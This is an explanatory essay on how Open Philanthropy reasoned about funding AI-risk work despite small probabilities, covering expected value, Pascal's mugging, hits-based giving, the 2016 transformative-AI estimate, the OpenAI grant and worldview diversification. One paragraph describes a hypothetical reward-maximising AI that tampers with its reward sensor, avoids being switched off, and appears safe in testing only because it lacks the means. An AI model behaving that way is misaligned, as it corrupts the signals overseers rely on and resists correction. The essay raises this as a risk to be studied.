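# How Open Philanthropy justified funding work on AI risk despite uncertain, low-probability payoffs

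## The problem of small chances and the policy of accepting likely failure

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is an American organisation that finds causes and projects for wealthy donors to fund. It began as GiveWell Labs, a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky co-founded in 2007, recommends charities with strong evidence behind them. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Good Ventures chose to set up the joint project instead of hiring its own foundation staff. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

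Karnofsky ran the new organisation for most of its early years. An editor's note on his *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* describes him as a co-founder and former chief executive who left in April 2024. The organisation took its present name, Coefficient Giving, in November 2025, when it said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Alexander Berger, now chief executive, reported in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over $200 million of it from other donors.

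The foundation's stated aim is to maximise expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. A project that is certain to save 10 lives has an expected value of 10 lives. So does a project with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. This aim causes problems when the chances are tiny. A project with a one in a billion chance of saving a trillion lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives, a hundred times that of the certain project, although it will almost certainly save nobody.

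Philosophers use the word fanaticism for letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any near-certain good. The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic. However low you put the probability, the stranger can raise the number of victims until paying has the higher expected value. Grants to prevent an AI catastrophe raise the same concern, since any one grant has a small chance of mattering and the stakes may include everyone alive.

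### The 2011 adjustment

Karnofsky responded to the problem of Pascal's mugging five years before Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he criticised donors who multiply a string of guesses together and treat the product as the value of a donation. Some of those he criticised held that charities working against human extinction must be the best ones, because so much was at stake that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

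He began with the example of review scores. A restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars shouldn't outrank one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, but it does if they are ranked by raw average. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate avoided this by adding to each beer's real reviews ten imaginary ones at the site-wide mean of 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review then scored only about 3.8, while one with a hundred scored about 4.9.

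Karnofsky's model for charity works the same way, with variances in place of review counts. (Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, wrote up the mathematics.) You start from a prior, which is the spread of values you would expect from an action before anyone hands you an estimate. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero. The estimate has an error, and the error follows a bell curve as well. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence, then gives an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Because the prior's mean is zero, only the estimate's share is left:

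adjusted value = estimate × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the adjusted value is 9.9, so you can take the estimate almost literally. If the error's standard deviation is 1, the adjusted value drops to 5. If it is 10, the adjusted value is just under 0.1.

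In the mugger's case, nobody can tell whether the right figure is zero or twice the claim, so Karnofsky set the standard deviation of the error equal to the claim. The adjusted value of a claim of X is then X/(X² + 1), which is just under 1/X when X is large, so a bigger promise is worth less. He contrasted this with a precaution that sounds severe: assuming a 99.99% chance that the whole estimate is worthless and keeping the remaining 0.01%.

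| Claimed value, X | Flat 99.99% discount | Adjustment against the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

The two methods give the same result for a claim of 100. Above that, the mugger can win by naming a larger number under the flat discount, but not under the prior.

Much of this depends on assuming that the error grows with the claim. If the error's standard deviation stays at 3, the multiplier is one tenth for every claim, so a claim of a million is still worth 100,000. The result also depends on using a bell curve, or normal distribution, for the prior, which makes huge values almost impossible from the start. Toby Ord, a philosopher then working with the charity group Giving What We Can, replied under the GiveWell post that the right distribution for the mugger's case is neither normal nor log-normal.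 If the prior has fat enough tails, meaning that it leaves more room for extreme values, the adjusted value need not fall as the claim rises.

The correct prior is also hard to determine. David Barry, another reader, started from a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it came from a charity in the top 5% of its kind. The prior expectation was about $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of those charities spanned four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, and about $260 if they spanned only one. Karnofsky admitted that he could not usefully state the correct prior for charity and that he trusted his intuitions more than the framework.

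The adjustment has a more important gap when it comes to fanaticism. It shrinks uncertain estimates, but a small chance can be known precisely. A ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and we know that figure almost exactly, so the formula barely changes the ticket's expected value. Karnofsky did not object to expected value as a goal, and he agreed with a commenter who read the post that way. His reason for ignoring the mugger therefore did not apply to a bet with a small but well-established chance of success.

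Even so, that post's author seems an unlikely backer of work on AI risk. In 2011 he preferred strong evidence that a donation does a lot of good to weak evidence that it might do far more, and nobody could have strong evidence about the effects of machines that did not yet exist.

### Hits-based giving

In the spring of 2016, Karnofsky proposed funding many projects that would probably fail, in the hope that a few very large successes would make up for the rest (*Hits-based giving*, 2016). He asked readers to compare two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent exactly 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Each has an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so Open Philanthropy would regard them as equally promising. The foundation was open even to work "more than 90% likely to fail", as long as the expected value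 was high enough.

That example only shows indifference between safe and risky grants. Karnofsky used the history of philanthropy to argue that the risky ones would often be the better choice. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crops in poor countries that many people regard as the start of the Green Revolution, which some credit with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States funded long-term legal projects whose success nobody could have predicted, and changed the legal profession. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good. He argued that one such success could make up for many failures.

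He also thought philanthropists were well placed to take these risks because they need neither a profit nor wide public approval. He compared giving to venture capital, where investors back many start-ups and earn most of their returns from a few. The comparison is useful but limited, because foundations don't receive the financial returns that show venture investors which companies succeeded. Coefficient Giving has since named poor feedback as one reason philanthropy does not work like an efficient market.

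Karnofsky dropped some ordinary rules of prudence that would have screened out grants of this kind. Staff would not require strong evidence or a high probability of success before funding something. They would listen to experts without deferring to them, take sides in controversies, and make grants that they could not fully justify in writing. They would accept the risk of looking overconfident and underinformed, and some real risk of being so. Karnofsky also declined to put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest and intellectual bubbles. He shared a house with people who thought about giving as he did, and barring his friends from advising him or seeking grants would have excluded some of the people whose opinions he valued most.

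Under Karnofsky's working principles, staff were to ask how important a problem was, how much other funders neglected it, and how much progress money could buy. They were to think through the best and worst plausible cases, and either study a field deeply or build trust with someone who had. A few people would make the decisions, and grants would go to strong leaders with few conditions. Each grant formally needed approval from both Karnofsky and Tuna. He also ruled out deception and coercion, since people convinced of unpopular ideas have done great harm by thinking the end justified the means.

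In this scheme, deep knowledge makes an estimate more reliable, as published evidence did in the 2011 essay. A specialist should make smaller errors than an outsider with a spreadsheet, so the specialist's estimate needs less shrinking. This reasonably reconciles the two essays, but outsiders can't check the specialist's judgment. Karnofsky conceded that Open Philanthropy's write-ups would not always give strangers enough reason to take its word.

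One working principle, that staff could use the best plausible case as a proxy for a project's importance, is harder to reconcile with the earlier argument. The best case is a large number with no probability attached, which is the sort of figure the mugger offers. The foundation has since moved some way back towards the 2011 position. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, which replaced the essay around the time of the name change, repeats the example of 500 and 5,000 deaths but adds that staff suspect their models and intuitions err more often towards optimism. They treat this as a practical reason to prefer a lower-risk grant in some cases.

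Accepting a 10% chance of success is not fanaticism. A funder that makes fifty independent grants at those odds should expect five successes, which make up for the failures, and has a 99.5% chance of at least one. If each grant instead has a one-in-a-million chance, the probability that any of the fifty succeeds is about 0.005%, and the funder will almost certainly spend all its money without a single success.

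But Karnofsky set no lower limit on probability. If his second grant instead had a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing 50 million deaths, its expected value would still be 500, and by the essay's reasoning a grantmaker should find it just as promising as the certain 500. Coefficient Giving now requires a minimum expected return on a grant, but a large enough payoff meets that requirement at any probability. The policy of accepting likely failure is therefore compatible with fanaticism, even though Karnofsky's own example is far from fanatical. Much then depends on how small the chances behind the actual grants were.

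### Counting the hits

It also matters whether a grant with a supposed 10% chance of success really has one. Karnofsky's historical cases can't settle that because they are all successes, and a success rate also depends on the number of failures. He acknowledged possible survivorship bias in a footnote to the Open Philanthropy essay. He argued that the donors he named would probably have appeared, before their gifts, on fairly short lists of prominent philanthropists interested in their issues. That narrows the pool of donors, but it doesn't show how many grants those donors and their peers made that failed.

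In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Wildeford (2016), a writer on effective giving, worried that hits-based giving without good selection would amount to random giving, with results no better than the average project. He suggested taking the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, adding up their biggest hits, and dividing by all the money they had spent. He offered $1,500, later raised to $2,000, for a satisfactory answer. A volunteer took on the project in March 2017, but it had stalled by August because most foundations had no public digital record of their grants, and the records that did exist mostly began after 2000.

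At a research event in June 2017, someone asked Karnofsky whether hits-based giving had the better record. He replied that he didn't know which approach was better and that the foundation had partly wanted to try this one and see (transcript in GiveWell, 2017). He doubted that anyone could work out the return on investment, since it is too hard to find all the things that didn't work.

The foundation at least knows about its own failures, and its staff at first planned to review every grant in depth. Davis (2018) explained in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* that they gave this up because, in a portfolio of long shots, closely tracking any single grant "isn't very informative". If one grant in ten is a hit, a run of ten grants will contain no hits 35% of the time. If only one in fifty is a hit, this will happen 82% of the time. Ten straight failures are weak evidence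 of which hit rate a funder has, and the evidence is even weaker when the possible hit rates are lower.

Some grants appear to have been hits. The foundation gave $3 million to campaigns against battery cages and was their main funder. The campaigns won pledges from over 200 American companies, which the US Department of Agriculture estimated would affect around 225 million hens. Davis cautioned that much or all of this success may have been inevitable, because the first pledges came before the money. Karnofsky (2019) claimed only "hints of impact" in farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform. That July, in *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, Berger compared the charities that GiveWell recommends with the foundation's grants for people alive today, such as those for criminal justice reform and scientific research. Such grants had produced fewer comparable hits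 than the foundation had expected.

The most systematic evidence comes from the probabilities that staff attach to predictions about their grants. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) checked the 743 predictions, out of 2,850, that someone had scored as true or false. Their average Brier score, a measure of error on which zero is perfect, was 0.217, modestly better than the 0.25 that constant guesses of 50% would get. Events that staff thought over 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight such predictions. Low forecasts matter more to a funder of long shots, and events with an average forecast of 6% happened 12% of the time. This suggests that staff do not routinely inflate small chances. But the forecasters mostly scored themselves. They were also predicting milestones within a few years, such as new hires and company pledges,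 which a grantee can meet without making any difference to AI risk.

Coefficient Giving now names misses as well as hits, though it gives no overall hit rate. Its early support for David Baker's protein-design laboratory preceded Baker's 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its grants for gene drives against malaria have not yet saved lives, and most of the pandemic funding its grantees lobbied for was never authorised.

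Results are harder to measure for work on AI risk, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that after a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two key organizations. The foundation helped to start Redwood and still funds it. This is a sign that the grants were useful, since they helped to build expertise that a leading company turned out to need, but it does not measure any reduction in the risk of disaster.

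Karnofsky expected to rely on intermediate signs of this kind. At the 2017 event, according to GiveWell's transcript, he said the foundation would count the people working on AI safety research and ask its technical advisers how good they were. He also said the ultimate goal of that work was to reduce "some very small, very far off risks". He made the remark offhand in answer to a question, but if he meant it literally, the 10% chance in his essay was a poor guide to the AI grants.

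## The 2016 case for making AI risk a priority

For years, Karnofsky had refused to treat a small chance of success as enough reason to fund work on AI risk. He first heard about the subject in 2007 from supporters of the Singularity Institute, a small American research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Three years later he wrote for GiveWell (2010) that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides", but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

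Karnofsky gave his reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012. The institute hoped to develop a theory of how to give a superhuman AI goals that people could live with. He thought that switching on such an AI without experiments would be more than 90% likely to end in disaster, even if a hundred highly qualified people had checked the design. He preferred what he called "tool AI", which would work like Google Maps, displaying a route and letting the user decide whether to take it. An "agent" would choose the best action and carry it out. He also doubted the organisation, which had few endorsements from experts and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080.

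Supporters often told him that even a tiny probability of success would justify a donation, an argument he had criticised in 2011. He again rejected it as a form of Pascal's mugging, and noted that the institute's most prominent figures didn't accept it either. But he thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause, and planned to investigate it.

By September 2016 Karnofsky had become an advocate. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had once assumed AI experts had good reasons for being unconcerned. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people in the field and came to suspect that most of their colleagues had never engaged with the question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic, gave him a way to test that suspicion. According to his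 longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it. Instead it received a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no researcher make the argument about tools that he himself had made.

Reports from a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico convinced Holden Karnofsky that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He concluded that no field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on these risks.

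That conclusion removed an objection but gave Karnofsky no positive reason to spend money. If nobody is an expert, neither the silence of AI researchers nor anyone's endorsement is much evidence. But he had noticed that the staff he met at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford rarely argued from tiny chances. They expected to give positive reasons for a probability of at least 1%, or at least 10%. He made his own case the same way.

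### At least 10%, and almost certainly at least 1%

Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that definition leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed one. AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could take over most of the world's full-time jobs, or work that earns over half of all wages, at roughly the cost of a person. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI-centred technology could also count if it became the main driver of such a transition.

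The definition is based on AI's effects on the world, so a system could be transformative without being conscious or having many human abilities. This makes the forecast easier to defend than a forecast of machines that match people at everything, because it could come true in more ways.

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, meaning that he was fairly confident a maximally thorough investigation would also arrive at 10% or more. He was highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. In 2011, his main worry about speculative numbers had been that further evidence might shrink them, and these lower bounds indicate how far he thought this estimate might shrink.

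Karnofsky put little weight on surveys. In the best one available, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked leading AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year given for a 10% chance of this was 2024, and the mean was 2034. But Karnofsky suspected that most people had answered off the cuff. Respondents might also have been unusually enthusiastic about AI, which would make their dates too early, or have failed to allow for the field's rapid growth, which would make them too late.

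Karnofsky relied more on long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, early-career AI researchers who were also close friends of his. With three other young researchers, they drew up a list of core problems that AI had not yet solved. The list didn't look especially long, and no item clearly required decades of trial and error. Recent progress also suggested that a single method could achieve a lot. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, had helped cut the best error rate in an image-recognition contest from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. Karnofsky thought that perhaps one to three more advances of similar generality could be enough for transformative AI. Taken together, the six researchers' estimates suggested that the probability of transformative AI was 10% or more.

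Outsiders could not check much of this. The list was unpublished, and Karnofsky conceded that a view based on so many undocumented conversations would not be highly convincing to readers. He still thought it differed from Pascal's mugging, because he would have lowered his figure if his advisers had found more open problems or given lower odds. He gave some other developments that might have sounded about as likely a probability of 5% or less, such as meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. The 10% figure was also within the range where he felt able to tell one probability from another.

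This is a good answer to the mugging objection as it applies to the arrival of AI. Unlike the mugger's victim, Karnofsky had evidence that could change his estimate, although much of it came from six people.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky assessed AI risk against the foundation's three usual criteria. He rated it extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability, or how much progress funding could achieve.

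Holden Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm, but he worried about two kinds of catastrophe. Terrorists or an authoritarian government could misuse a very powerful technology, or a capable system could pursue a badly specified goal. As an example of the second, he described a system that learns by maximising a reward signal. If it were capable enough, it could tamper with the sensor so that the reading was always at the maximum, and then avoid being switched off. It might look safe in testing simply because it did not yet have the means to do this.

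Karnofsky's impression was that such accidents did not have "a high overall likelihood", since people would take precautions, but that they might still be likely enough to matter, given the stakes. He argued that even after a 90% discount for the chance that transformative AI would not arrive within 20 years, the stakes were higher than in any area of American policy the foundation had explored.

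Karnofsky considered these risks neglected because only a few organisations worked on them. Most had ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good, and had little contact with mainstream AI research. Elon Musk had paid for most of one large grant programme but had since turned to OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale, though he acknowledged that the AI companies might do all the necessary work themselves.

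Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because transformative AI might be more than 100 years away and work done now "could easily be futile". But he argued that if it arrived within 20 years, it would probably resemble existing systems closely enough for present research to be relevant. Even if the research proved useless, he argued, the money would still have increased the number of technically trained people thinking about the problem. He also thought philanthropists were especially well placed to give a young field this kind of slow and steady support.

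### Three probabilities

An AI grant prevents a catastrophe only if transformative AI arrives, if it would otherwise have led to catastrophe, and if the grant changes that outcome. Karnofsky's 10% is the probability of the first condition only, and he gave no number for the other two.

| Probability | Karnofsky's view in May 2016 | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives within 20 years | At least 10%; with high confidence, at least 1% | 10% |
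| It leads to catastrophe, if it arrives | Accidents not highly likely overall; no number | 10% |
| The funding prevents that catastrophe | Reasonable tractability; no number | 1% |

The second and third values in the last column are invented for illustration. Multiplying the three values gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that the funding prevents the catastrophe. About 7.4 billion people were alive in 2016, so if the catastrophe would have killed everyone, the funding saves 740,000 lives in expectation. If we replace the 10% chance of arrival with the 1% floor, the figure is 74,000.

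These numbers are large even though they leave out future generations. Some arguments for preventing extinction depend on the vast number of people who might live later. A sceptic can reject those arguments and still accept this one, because the case for prioritising AI risk could be strong counting only people already alive.

The case depends heavily on the third probability, the chance that the grant prevents the catastrophe when there is one to prevent. Karnofsky's hypothetical safe grant prevented one death for every $2,000. To match that, a $30 million grant has to save 15,000 lives in expectation. If the first two probabilities are 10% each, the third needs to be only about 1 in 4,900. If the probability of arrival is instead at its 1% floor, the third needs to be about 1 in 490. In both cases the grant is still worth making by this arithmetic, even though the overall chance that it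 saves everyone is roughly 1 in 490,000.

The problem of tiny probabilities therefore returns at the last step. Karnofsky could explain why he put the probability of transformative AI arriving at 10% rather than 5%. He offered no comparable basis for distinguishing a 1 in 490 chance of changing the outcome from a 1 in 49,000 chance, though the grant is worth a hundred times less at the lower probability.

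Making many AI grants does less to ensure that at least one succeeds than it would in ordinary hits-based giving, because the grants tend to fail together. If transformative AI doesn't arrive, or arrives safely, none of them prevents a catastrophe. Under the illustrative numbers, even grants certain to stop any AI disaster would have a 99% chance of having none to stop in those 20 years.

Karnofsky's answer to the third probability was to build the field. This was sensible, because a larger group of capable researchers could be useful under many different futures, including those in which transformative AI takes much longer than 20 years. But researchers reduce the risk only if they find something that works and AI developers adopt it. Growth in the field is therefore an early sign of progress, but we can't tell from it how large the third probability is.

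### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 the foundation tried to influence the outcome more directly by recommending $30 million for OpenAI over three years, far more than it had given any other group working on AI risk (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and the foundation proposed this broader partnership in reply.

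The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Since nobody could plan well for a decade ahead, a close relationship with a leading laboratory would also help the foundation respond to whatever happened. On the grant page, the foundation described a general willingness "to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact".

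OpenAI did become one of the most important AI companies, so that part of the reasoning held up. It is harder to say whether the grant reduced the risk, because most of OpenAI's work in 2017 was on advancing AI, and general support for OpenAI could have made a catastrophe more likely by leaving less time to prepare. The simple multiplication in the worked example leaves out the chance that the funding causes harm, which needs to be weighed against the third probability.

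In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later asked Karnofsky about the criticism. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force. He thought it was probably much more interested in the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He also distinguished the grant from OpenAI's overall record, since much of the grant's purpose was to gain a part in early decisions. He said this had brought benefits, but he did not name a decision that the board seat had changed.

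The money alone probably made little difference, because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI's backers had committed. If so, the grant's value lies mostly in what Karnofsky achieved on the board. The foundation had planned to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI’s activities", which was the right question, but outsiders have little evidence with which to answer it.

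### Friends, advisers and the echo chamber

The same grant page disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and its rival DeepMind were the two laboratories most worth getting close to. Amodei had therefore helped produce the 10% estimate, advised the funder and worked for the recipient. These were not independent endorsements, though his judgment may have been excellent. In 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic, which the Amodeis had co-founded, according to the encyclopedia entry *Holden Karnofsky*.

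Karnofsky had raised the worry himself in May 2016, listing among his reservations the risk that the foundation was in an "echo chamber" of its closest advisers and the effective altruism community. His essay on hits-based giving had rejected excluding friends but offered other safeguards. Open Philanthropy would disclose connections to decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments and consult staff who had no such ties. Key staff would try to understand the main issues for themselves and ask how their relationships might be distorting their view.

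By the second May post, Open Philanthropy had requested 35 conversations with AI researchers it did not already know well, making a special effort to find sceptics, and had held 25 of them. About three-quarters of those were with senior industry researchers or tenure-track academics. Staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and most of the researchers who had a view seemed broadly supportive. Karnofsky reported that the conversations made the foundation slightly more positive about the cause.

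A slight change was about right. The conversations were often short, and most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question, so their support is weak evidence that 10% was a good estimate. A few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, so the interviews probably missed some of the plan's best-informed critics. They are still decent evidence that people outside Karnofsky's circle didn't find the plan absurd.

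In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publicly disclosing its staff's personal relationships with the organisations it funded, though decision-makers would still hear about them. Readers of later grant pages could no longer expect the kind of disclosure that had let them judge the OpenAI grant.

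## Dividing money between worldviews as a limit on expected value

By the end of 2016 Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk, farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform and other causes that are very hard to compare. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, published that December, explained why Open Philanthropy didn't just pick the best one. He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. Worldview diversification meant putting significant resources behind each worldview the foundation found highly plausible.

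Dividing money between worldviews could limit how much a funder spends on the basis of an argument about enormous stakes, which hits-based giving did not do. If the argument is wrong, the funder loses only part of its budget.

### The case for backing one worldview

Karnofsky began with the case against his own policy. GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns spared over 200 hens from battery cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a person's should conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the charity. If a person's year is worth 100 times as much as a hen's, the campaigns still do 100 times as much good, but if hens don't matter morally, they do none.

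The two causes are therefore unlikely to be about equally good, and betting on the one that might be far better has the higher expected value. Even if you think there is only a 1% chance that the campaigns are 10,000 times better than the health charity, their expected value is still 100 times as high.

As with hits-based giving, Karnofsky wanted the foundation to be risk neutral and judge its options by expected value alone. A philanthropist whose grants all fail doesn't go bankrupt, as an investor who loses everything does. Karnofsky therefore couldn't defend dividing the money between worldviews as a precaution, and needed reasons that a risk-neutral funder would accept.

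### What diminishing returns can do

One reason was diminishing returns, meaning each further dollar spent on a cause does less good than the one before. For causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, Karnofsky thought tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities. He guessed that spending ten times as much would do only about twice as much good.

In a footnote, he gave the example of a funder with ten equal sums of money and ten worldviews to choose from. One sum does X good in each of nine worldviews and 5X in the tenth. Putting one sum into each worldview yields 9X + 5X = 14X. Putting all the money into the tenth yields only 10X, because ten times the money does only twice the good there.

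Another footnote supposes that the funder's estimates contain mistakes. One of the ten worldviews, and nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000X, and another is worth nothing. Spreading the money yields at least 1,008X, because it is sure to reach the exceptional worldview. Concentrating it yields 2 × (10% × 1,000X + 10% × 0 + 80% × 5X) = 208X. (The footnote prints an 8 where the zero belongs, but its total is right.)

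This nearly fivefold advantage depends on diminishing returns as well as uncertainty. If ten times the money did ten times the good, concentrating would yield 1,040X, slightly more than the 1,011X that spreading yields on average. Uncertainty matters because it shrinks the favourite's lead. When any of the ten might be the exceptional one, the favourite has an expected value of 104X per sum, compared with 100.8X for each of the others.

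A large enough lead changes the result. If the leading worldview is k times as good as each of the others, spreading the money yields k + 9 and concentrating it yields 2k. The two are equal when k is 9, and concentrating yields more when k is higher.

A funder can also divide the money unevenly. Suppose the good done under each worldview grows with the 0.30th power of the money, so that ten times the money always does about twice as much good. If the leading worldview does k times as much good as each of the others with the same money, the best split gives it k^1.43 times as much money as each of them, because the last dollar then does the same amount of good under every worldview.

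| Leader's advantage, k | Even split | Everything on the leader | Leader's share in the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14X | 10X | 53% |
| 9 | 18X | 18X | 72% |
| 100 | 109X | 200X | 99% |
| 10,000 | 10,009X | 20,000X | 99.998% |

When k is 10,000, the other nine worldviews share about $17,000 of every $1 billion. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not prevent fanaticism, because a worldview with a large enough claim still gets almost all the money. Karnofsky conceded that a lead of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

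### Worldviews "in the same ballpark"

The argument therefore works only if the worldviews are fairly close in expected value. Karnofsky judged that the plausible ones were "in the same ballpark", despite his own arithmetic about hens. He knew that some people favoured work on the far future even if the arguments for it were more than 99% likely to be misguided. He replied that they had, in effect, left themselves no realistic possibility of changing their minds. He saw his own uncertainty as a different kind, hard to model but probably something like cluster thinking.

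He had explained that idea in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Cluster thinking means weighing several separate lines of reasoning and limiting how far any one of them can move the decision. Sequence thinking means putting your best guess at each step into a single model and accepting the result.

Karnofsky compared a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might improve the odds of space colonisation. His sequence thinker halves the vaccine charity's estimate twice to allow for errors and weak management, and cuts the space charity's estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, leaving 1/8,000 of it. The sequence thinker still prefers the space charity if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, which it easily can be when it counts everyone who might one day live in space. A cluster thinker treats the same calculation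 as one uncertain point in the space charity's favour, and prefers the vaccine charity because it has better management, support from experts and a good record among similar charities.

This method gives a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising, so Pascal's mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. The 2011 adjustment had the same effect, but it shrank the estimate itself, while cluster thinking limits the estimate's influence on the decision.

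GiveWell's post gave good reasons to distrust extreme results. The economist Robin Hanson had argued for cryonics, the freezing of bodies for possible revival, using ten propositions that he thought were each 50–80% likely. If one of them actually has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the argument fails. Successful forecasters combine several models, and if one component of a forecasting system differs from the rest by a factor of ten billion, the most likely explanation is a coding error.

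But these reasons don't establish how strict the limit should be or that the worldviews are close in value. Karnofsky reached the "ballpark" judgement by discounting uncertain estimates. He could plausibly reply that this maximises expected value more reliably than any single model does, but nobody can check that by calculation, because his method is meant to override calculations.

Like the 2011 adjustment, the limit does not apply to small chances that are precisely known, because Karnofsky accepted that cluster and sequence thinking agree when an expected-value calculation is robust enough. More research can also justify giving an argument more weight. Karnofsky listed effective altruists' views on global catastrophic risks among the ideas he had once underrated because he hadn't realised how much work had gone into them.

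### An agreement behind a veil of ignorance

Karnofsky also gave another argument that doesn't require comparing the value of different worldviews. He imagined people with different values making an agreement before they know how much money each will have, which he called a kind of veil of ignorance, after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls. They might agree that anyone who ends up far richer than the rest will fund each person's favourite cause up to the point of diminishing returns. By their own standards, the richest person would lose only 50% of the good they could have done, because a tenth of the money does half the good.

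They would agree because each can expect to achieve more with the agreement than without it. Suppose there are ten people, and one, chosen at random, will get all the money. Without the agreement, each has a one in ten chance of achieving 2 units of what they value and otherwise achieves nothing, so the average is 0.2 units. With the agreement, each is certain of 1 unit, which is five times as much. This gain also depends on diminishing returns. If ten times the money did ten times the good, each person would average 1 unit with or without the agreement.

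The agreement blocks fanaticism more directly than diminishing returns do. It doesn't require anyone to decide how many hens are worth one person, so nobody can get a larger share of the money by claiming that their cause is 10,000 times as important.

In 2018, Karnofsky gave another reason to distrust such comparisons, which is that the same beliefs can lead to opposite decisions depending on the unit of measurement. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a chicken's life counts for 1% of a person's, and a 90% chance that it counts for almost nothing. If you measure everything in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.1% of a person on average, which is enough to direct a lot of money to chickens. If you measure everything in chicken lives, a person is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other, so the average is astronomical and people get nearly all the money.

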